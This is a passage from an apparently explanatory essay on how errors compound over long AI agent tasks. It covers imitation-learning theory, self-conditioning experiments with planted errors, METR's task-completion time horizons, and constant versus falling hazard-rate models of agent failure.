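The chance of a run with no mistakes is still 90.5% for 100 steps, because what happens after the first mistake can't affect it. Errors that spread therefore don't make the product rule overestimate the chance of a clean run, but they can make it greatly underestimate that chance if someone uses the average accuracy over all the steps as p. In the example, the learner's average accuracy is 95.1%, and 0.951¹⁰⁰ is less than 1%. This figure is too low because the calculation treats each long string of mistakes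 as many separate errors.

Where spreading errors do harm is in tasks that give credit for partial work, and in tasks that the agent could otherwise have rescued. In the three-state model, they lower the recovery rate. (Sinha and colleagues have measured a related tendency in language models, which they call *self-conditioning*.)

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is a training method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then drives by itself, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action. The learner trains again on the old and new examples, and the cycle repeats. Because the training examples now include situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to, it can reduce its error rate to ε in those situations too. It then makes about Tε mistakes over T steps.

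Corrective training helps only with mistakes that an expert could recover from. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over T steps with an error rate of ε, the extra cost is at most uTε. If a good driver could always limit the damage to three bad steps, u is 3, and at an error rate of one in a thousand the extra cost is at most 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200. But if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, even an expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound again grows with the square of T.

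Having experts write corrections for every kind of mistake a language model makes would be far too expensive, but it may not be necessary. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model may still continue a passage sensibly when the passage is unlike any in its training data. The imitation-learning result describes the worst case, and experiments are needed to find out how close a given model comes to it.

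Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the square can disappear even without corrections from the expert. They studied training with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Developers train language models to predict text in the same way. The result applies when

- the learner uses the same adjustable numbers at every step, as language models do;
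- some setting of those numbers would reproduce the expert exactly;
- the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

Under these conditions, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run has an upper limit that is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and doesn't depend on the run's length. If there are enough demonstrations to bring this limit down to 1%, the expected loss is at most 1% of the run's length, even if a departure spoils the whole run. The loss therefore grows at most linearly with length. In the older analysis, ε stayed fixed as T grew, so the chance of a departure also grew with T.

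When the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed to learn anything useful can again grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if the learner consults the expert during training. The growth is linear if the expert can recover from any deviation with little loss. Growth is also not quadratic when the score for the whole task has a fixed maximum, such as one point for success, instead of a maximum that grows with length.

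In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not lead to larger losses relative to the maximum score. Their simplified tests on text generation mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly. The theorem is harder to apply to models trained on human writing, because people continue the same sentence in different ways and no setting of a model's parameters is likely to reproduce all of them exactly. The researchers left a thorough study of such mismatches to later work. The result does rule out the claim that copying an expert one step at a time necessarily makes losses grow with the square of the task's length.

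### LeCun's argument today

LeCun was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025 (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). Some of his supporting claims now look wrong. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use as things language models were not good for. In a later debate reported by The Decoder, Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown replied that current models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

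In March 2026, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted LeCun as saying that language models are "becoming really good at generating code", though he doesn't expect this to lead to human-level intelligence. Code is a favourable case in the three-state model. An agent can run tests to find its errors, which raises r, and can restore an earlier version of the program, which keeps b low. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account, or a robot that drops a glass, may be unable to undo the mistake.

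The best current form of LeCun's argument is therefore about irreversible errors. If an agent chooses its actions without foreseeing their results, it may keep making such errors at a roughly constant rate. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, however small the rate is, and checks that run only after the damage is done don't help. At a conference in June 2026, LeCun said his new company was working towards systems that can "anticipate the outcome of their own actions", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). This version of the argument applies whether or not a model writes one token at a time, because it depends on how often the agent makes irreversible errors that it should have foreseen.

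LeCun's proposed redesign centres on a *world model*, a program that predicts what state the world will be in after a series of actions. Before acting, the system searches for the actions that would bring it closest to its goal without breaking its safety limits. LeCun also favours *energy-based models*, which score a whole candidate output. As *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains, such a model doesn't fix its output one token at a time, so errors can't compound from one token to the next. The drawback is that exact probabilities are infeasible to compute, because they require a sum over every possible output.

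However, prediction errors can also compound in a planner of this kind, because LeCun's design looks several actions ahead by applying the same world model repeatedly, with each prediction as the input to the next. He would keep these chains of predictions short by planning at several levels. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level handles getting to the airport and catching a plane, and a lower level handles going down to the street and finding a taxi. The system could also check the actual result of each action and plan again from there.

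Language-model agents can do versions of both, since they can write a plan in broad stages and read the result of one action before choosing the next. LeCun's design would have the advantage on long tasks if it predicted irreversible mistakes more often than those agents do. We can't use (1 − e)ⁿ to find out whether it would, because e is an input to the formula.

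## Does a model stay equally accurate as it works through a chain?

The product rule assumes that the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. Testing this on a language model requires a chain whose steps are all equally hard. Otherwise, errors might increase only because the later steps are harder. A tax return, for example, starts with the taxpayer's name and address, so mistakes in the later boxes don't show that the taxpayer grew careless.

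Sinha and colleagues built a task that repeats the same step. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In the simplest version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The user chooses the words, so the model has nothing to plan, and it needs no outside knowledge except how to add.

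Here are three turns, using numbers from the researchers' example prompt.

| Turn | Word | Its number | Correct total | A run with one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

In the last column, the model makes its only mistake at turn 2. At turn 3 it correctly subtracts 64 from the wrong total, so turn 3 counts as accurate, but the task has failed. The researchers chose a wide range of numbers so that a second mistake would be unlikely to cancel the first.

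### How long the models lasted

Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, attempted 100 versions of the task. They had to answer directly, without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

By the step-horizon formula, a model with a constant reliability of 99% would have lasted 69 turns. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an average reliability of about 95.5%, well below what the first turn suggested. The average was lower because the model's turn-by-turn accuracy fell during the run, even though the turns didn't get harder.

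Most of the models were about equally accurate on the first turn, but the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. A test of single steps would therefore have missed most of the difference between them.

The models stayed nearly perfect at lookup and at addition when each was tested alone, even over long runs, so neither skill was the problem. Accuracy fell slowly when the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to maintain the total, and much faster when the model also had to look up the numbers. Roughly a tenth of the samples broke the required format, a failure unrelated to arithmetic. The rate was higher for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote out a whole sum where only the total belonged.

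### Long input or earlier mistakes?

The decline has two possible causes. The input grows with every turn, and language models tend to do worse on long inputs. The model's own mistakes also accumulate in that input and might lead to more mistakes. In an ordinary run, a longer history usually contains more errors, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of the number of earlier turns by rewriting the model's conversation history. They replaced its earlier answers with their own, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Only the share of errors differed between conditions.

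Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so long input alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. This second effect is *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its input contains its own earlier errors.

Model size helped with only one of the two effects. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate. The researchers think this happens because developers train language models largely to continue a text in the most likely way. If a transcript shows an assistant getting sums wrong, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and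 larger models are better at that.

A planted error can also spoil a run without causing new mistakes if the model carries it forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, work through a ledger of up to 400 records. For each record, the model had to write the record's position in the sequence, copy a code and add two numbers. At about the hundredth record, Serval changed the position number in the model's answer to one that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the numbering was still ten too high 16 to 20 records later.

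The model counted correctly from a wrong number, so its later steps were accurate by Sinha and colleagues' measure, and the count showed no sign of self-conditioning. The two results are compatible, because one planted error is a much milder test than a history full of errors, and adding 1 is easier than looking up a number and adding it. In the three-state model of recovery, though, these runs stayed contaminated. The correct earlier numbers were still in the input, but the model never used them to repair the count.

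### When later steps really are harder

Serval's ledger also shows that a rise in errors can easily mislead. The model had to mark a record as a duplicate when its code had already appeared. The hazard rate for errors in this part of the task rose from about 0.2% per record in the first 200 records to 1.1% in the rest.

However, the later records included harder cases, since a duplicate can't appear 150 records after its original until that many records have gone by. After record 200, the model missed 20 of the 80 duplicates that were 150 records from their originals, but only 4 of the 100 that were 5 or 40 records away. Its accuracy on these closer duplicates had not fallen, as it had missed 7 of 120 earlier in the run. It also wrongly marked 39 new codes as duplicates after record 200, compared with one before, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse them with.

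In other parts of the same task, errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per record, although the data can't rule out a moderate rise. The position count had no errors in 8,000 records, and a second machine gave the same result. A single score for each record would have combined a rising error rate, a roughly steady one and one of zero.

The previously perfect count went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, while copying and adding showed no clear change. So an agent's software can make one kind of step less reliable by adding irrelevant text. These results come from a single small model, and larger Qwen3 models made far fewer errors with duplicates.

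### Reasoning, reminders and shorter histories

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate work before they answer, and developers train them to do this by rewarding correct results. Sinha and colleagues repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

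They suggest two explanations. Training that rewards success may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each turn depend less on the ones before it. They read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

Ordinary models, in this case Gemma3, still got worse as planted errors increased, even when asked to think step by step. This test is harder to interpret because the researchers had to invent working that led to each planted wrong answer, and such working can go wrong in many ways.

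Shortening the history also helped. Gemma3 12B lasted longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it could see, the better it did. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. It would work badly for a task like arranging a trip to a wedding, where later steps still depend on details in the invitation.

Telling the models to check themselves gave mixed results. At each turn they had to verify the previous total and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checking used up the space for input sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

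An accurate outside record worked much better in Serval's test. With a short reminder of the correct count before every message, the model recovered from a corrupted count within two records in all 20 runs. In a further test, with irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. Meaningless text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight recovered for at least five records, and four of those later went wrong again. The reminders were always right because the experimenter's program kept the count, so an agent would need an equally reliable record.

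Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can also make it much less accurate. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. The calculation took 196 calls to software tools, which did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from call to call. With its earlier reasoning kept in the input, the model produced the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer on one hosting service. The success rate fell sharply when that reasoning was removed.

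The Qwen3 models also lost their earlier reasoning in the running-sum test, yet they did well, perhaps because each answer shows the running total. Missing information alone doesn't explain the failures in the MD5 test, though. When Pai and Xian moved the MD5 reasoning, word for word, into the visible part of the model's replies, the model still failed, usually within the first 24 calls. It seems to depend on having that text in the place where it learned to use it.

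If the 196 calls were equally reliable and independent, 21 successes in 34 runs would mean a step reliability of about 99.75%. That estimate is generous because it leaves out another 71 runs on the same service that never produced a fingerprint. Counting all 71 as failures lowers it to about 99.2%, though some were development runs that the researchers had stopped themselves. The errors were also spread unevenly. Seven long runs skipped the same eight of the calculation's 64 rounds, 40 to 47, and an average error rate per call can't represent a failure tied to one place in the procedure.

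### How many steps in one turn?

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a list of words all at once and asked only for the final total. They measured the longest list each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, none of the models tested managed more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 with its 670 billion parameters. The leading models of 2025 did far better when they used reasoning.

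| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Equivalent constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the step-horizon formula with a success rate of 80%. It understates how often the models make mistakes, because the test counts only the final answer and a reasoning model can catch a mistake in its working before it answers. The test used only 20 to 50 samples for each leading model, so the difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 may be chance. GPT-5's fivefold lead is too large to dismiss as chance.

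Adding a list of numbers is also not a strict chain, because one can add them in any order or in separate groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test by having models multiply 2 × 2 matrices, small grids of numbers for which the order matters. Computer scientists generally believe that, unlike a sum, a long product of this kind can't be reduced to a fixed number of stages. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written working, but with reasoning they managed much longer products.

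Dividing a fixed number of steps into turns differently changed how well models did, although under the product rule it should make no difference. The effect also varied by model. Qwen3-32B did worse when the same work was split into many short turns. Gemma3 12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly with turns in between. A step reliability measured with one word per turn may therefore be wrong for the same model with ten words per turn.

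These scores are now a year old, and there appear to be no published results for 2026's leading models on the running-sum test. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) gives some idea of how newer models handle longer chains, though its task is very different: writing code for working 3D scenes. Scores fell as the number of stages in a scene increased. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra on its own and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored about a fifth of what they had on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. Current models can still fail on longer chains, but the product rule predicts falling scores even when reliability is constant. Their accuracy at each stage would be needed to tell whether they become less accurate along the way.

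### From running totals to real work

The running-sum task has one correct answer at every turn. An agent that books a trip can depart from its instructions and still get a good result, because many flights are acceptable and it can make the bookings in several sensible orders. Its steps also vary in difficulty, and it may have hundreds of actions to choose from. Sinha and colleagues regard success on the running-sum task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

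Their scoring also gives no credit for recovery between turns. Suppose the model in the example had reported 67 at turn 2, noticed the mistake, and reported the correct −7 at turn 3. The task would still have counted as a failure. Taken literally, the definition of step accuracy would count the correction as a second mistake, since −7 is not 67 minus 64. The horizons from the multi-turn test therefore measure how soon the first error appears, even if the model could have recovered from it.

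To look for signs of self-conditioning in more realistic work, the researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, resembled self-conditioning. The figures were 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and web searches. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

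This evidence is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. The researchers acknowledge that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it has no better idea, and might have done the same with a clean history. Settling this would require putting two copies of an agent in the same situation, one with earlier mistakes in its record and one without.

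### Training on longer chains

The later steps of a chain can also be unreliable because the model has had little useful practice at them. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, studied this with tasks that have the same rules and require the same kind of reasoning but differ in the number of actions. Length alone made training severely unstable. The agents had trouble finding successful sequences of actions, and after a long attempt it was hard to tell which actions had caused it to succeed or fail.

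The product rule explains much of the difficulty of training agents on long tasks. An agent that gets each action right 80% of the time completes a four-step task in 41% of attempts, but a 32-step task only about once in 1,260. If the reward comes only at the end, almost every attempt at the longer task gets no reward, even those that went wrong only at the last action. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of such training, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them avoids this growth.

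Kim and colleagues instead reduced the number of decisions the agent had to make, by letting it choose larger actions that bundle several small ones or by dividing the goal into subgoals. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports more stable training and better results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter versions of a task could often do longer versions without further training.

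Practice on short tasks doesn't always carry over well to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that learned four-step tasks from worked examples until it made no mistakes on them. It then solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. When every earlier action in its input was correct, it chose the right next action beyond the fourth step 68.8% of the time on the eight-step tasks and 50.4% of the time on the sixteen-step tasks. Self-conditioning can't account for the drop, because those inputs contained no earlier errors.

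These figures fit the product rule well if reliability can change along the chain. Four perfect steps followed by four at 68.8% give a 22% chance of success, close to the 25% that the model achieved. Four perfect steps followed by twelve at 50.4% give about one chance in 3,700. It would therefore be wrong to assume that reliability measured on the first four steps holds for the rest. Training on tasks of the full length improved the results, so the model was capable of the later steps. But longer tasks also gave it more accumulated material to keep track of, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that material from the effect of the number of steps.

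## How does AI agents' success fall as tasks take people longer?

Counting steps is a good way to measure running totals and ledgers, where every step is the same size, but a bad way to measure most real jobs, because one agent may fix a bug in ten actions and another in two hundred. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. If agents fail at a steady rate, as the product rule implies, their success should fall predictably as this time increases. This relationship should also show how short a task must be for an agent to complete it 99% of the time, though estimates of that length differ greatly.

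### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents on about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measured the length of most tasks by hiring professionals to work as quickly as they could, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours.) The other lengths are estimates. An agent typically attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

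METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit that agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

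Both horizons therefore come from the same two numbers. As METR points out, this means an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its extra successes make the whole curve shallower.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and is a poor guide to how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at once. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

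### The latest values

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks. METR (2026) raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes more than 30 hours. A few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

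In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours. But in records of real work inside AI companies, he finds 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One required models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information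 that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are rough and second-hand, so the example below uses Opus 4.6, whose results METR has analysed in detail.

Estimates of how fast the horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of their values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

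### A constant chance of failing per minute

In his 2025 paper, Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a *half-life*, like that of a radioactive atom. Writing T₅₀ for it,

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

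The model also gives the horizon for any success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The multiplier is 0.32 for 80%, 1/69 for 99% and 1/693 for 99.9%. (One copy of Ord's paper mistakenly prints 1/70 for both 99% and 99.9%.) The numbers 69 and 693 are also the product rule's step horizons for steps that are 99% and 99.9% reliable.

Under this model, agents reach high reliability after a predictable delay. The 99% horizon has to double about six times to reach the present length of the 50% horizon. That takes about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that METR had found when Ord wrote, or 22 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

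Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, even though his has one adjustable number instead of two. He thought that if his model was right, it was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He called the match suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

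The success rates of the people in METR's study didn't fit a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data might mix people of different ability.

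### A hazard rate that falls

Gus Hamilton tested Ord's proposal in January 2026 with the *Weibull distribution*, a standard curve for lifetimes that lets the hazard rate change:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The added number k is called the shape. When k is 1, the formula gives Ord's curve. When k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a machine that wears out, and when k is below 1, it falls. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was at one hour.

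Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. Ord describes the estimates as clustering around 0.6 and changing little as models improved. The value for people was about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every task length, but their rates fell with length in much the same way as those of older models.

On 4 February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis and wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

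The table shows what this means for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. For comparison, the last column uses the human shape with the same horizon.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 10-minute tasks | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| Success on 12-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 48-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
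| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 34 min |
| 99% horizon | 10 min | 37 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

A falling hazard helps someone who wants to try a very long task and can tolerate failure. But it shortens the longest task suitable for someone who needs near-certain success from ten minutes to 37 seconds.

METR's 80% horizons allow a rough check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, and Ord used METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

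| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Shape that would give this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The ratio would be 0.32 with a constant hazard and 0.15 with a shape parameter of 0.6. All three ratios are below 0.32, and only the oldest is closer to 0.32 than to 0.15.

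The ratios get smaller from one model to the next, but three numbers are too few to show that newer models are becoming less dependable relative to their 50% horizon. METR corrected a mistake in March 2026 that had made its curves too shallow, so the first two ratios are probably slightly low. Opus 4.6 is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, where the slope is hard to estimate. When METR compared ways of predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, giving every model the same slope worked best.

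*Research acceleration* (2026) provides a separate test, based on records of OpenAI's own research work. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so the second figure would be 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, where squaring gives 5%. Success fell more slowly in both months than it would under a constant hazard, and a Weibull curve would need a shape parameter between 0.4 and 0.5 to match.

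These figures also give a prediction for short tasks. If the typical task in the first group takes 2 hours 50 minutes, a constant hazard that matches the 46% success rate puts the 80% horizon at 49 minutes, and a Weibull curve through both October figures puts it at about ten minutes. Naam put it at 16 minutes, after adjusting OpenAI's success rates upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The Weibull prediction is much closer to Naam's figure, although the success rates and the human times are both estimates.

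### Do agents get more reliable as they work?

METR's data record whether an attempt succeeded but not when a failed attempt went wrong, so they can't show whether an agent makes its mistakes early in a run and then works more reliably. The falling hazard rate in Hamilton's analysis comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, not from observing agents during a run.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. The assistant's hazard rate fell in this way, without any improvement in the assistant, because some of its jobs were routine and others were hard. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

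GPT-5's success varied widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six independent attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. So success on most of these tasks depended much less on luck than on whether GPT-5 could do the particular task. OpenAI reports that its agents' success also varied by kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models.

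Errors in the task lengths also make the hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose METR lists an hour-long task at ten minutes. An agent that fails it will appear to have failed a very short task. If METR lists a five-hour task at 20 hours, an agent that completes it will appear to have completed a very long one. Both errors make the success rate appear to fall more gradually than it really does.

These errors are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With a Weibull curve, the correction raises Opus 4.6's 80% ratio from about 0.10 to 0.18, which corresponds to a shape of about 0.66 instead of 0.5. METR warns against relying on these numbers,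 but they suggest that part of the apparent fall in the hazard rate comes from errors in the task lengths.

Human time may also be the wrong scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The risk per minute of human work evidently varies with task length, so neither a constant nor a smoothly falling hazard per minute can be exactly right.

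### Would it hurt to use fresh agents?

Suppose a company splits a 12-hour task among four agents, who work three hours each in turn. If the hazard rate really fell during each run, splitting the task would lower the chance of success, because each new agent would start again at the high early hazard rate. With a shape of 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon, an agent completes 74% of three-hour tasks, so four in a row would succeed only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for one agent. Twelve agents doing an hour each would succeed 15% of the time.

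Suppose instead that the curve comes from a mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard. Half are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of four hours. One agent completes 88% of the easy 12-hour tasks and 12.5% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. Four agents working in turn, each doing a quarter of the task, complete exactly the same share. Each quarter succeeds 96.8% of the time on an easy task and 59.5% on a hard one, and 0.968⁴ is 88% while 0.595⁴ is 12.5%.

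A hard task is usually hard in all its parts, so the four quarters of the job tend to succeed or fail together. Someone who looked only at the averages would miss this and still expect a loss, because the agents complete 78% of three-hour tasks overall and 0.78⁴ is 37%. That calculation treats each quarter as a new task drawn at random from the whole mixture.

Fresh agents could even do better if long inputs and earlier mistakes make a model less accurate. For example, Gemma3 12B kept a running total for longer when it could see fewer of its past turns. But a new agent needs to know what the last one learned. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. In such a task, the harm from a poor handover could outweigh the benefit of a fresh start.

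A falling curve is therefore not evidence against splitting work, because the curve could look the same whether splitting hurts, helps or makes no difference. Testing the effect of splitting would require running the same tasks with and without handovers.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The evidence counts against a constant hazard but is compatible with many other curves. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon only 1/20 as long as METR's curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

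The gap depends on how the curves are fitted. If both pass exactly through Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons, the 99% horizon is 19 seconds on METR's curve and seven seconds on the Weibull curve. The curves then predict failure rates of 2.0% and 2.8% on one-minute tasks. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 2,000 one-minute tasks, about ten times as many tasks as METR has in total.

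Any such curve may also be wrong for very short tasks. With a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the Weibull curve for people gives a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds, too short for a person to do anything. METR's professionals often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, which would distort the human curve.

Agents also fail some very easy tasks, and those few failures affect the whole fitted curve. METR tried refitting the curve for Opus 4.6 with every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The original curve was shallow mainly because of a few surprising failures on easy tasks.

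If those failures reflect a small chance of error that doesn't depend on task length, time horizons at the highest success rates may not exist. In one of its alternative curves, METR capped success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Under that curve, no task is short enough for an agent to succeed 99.9% of the time.

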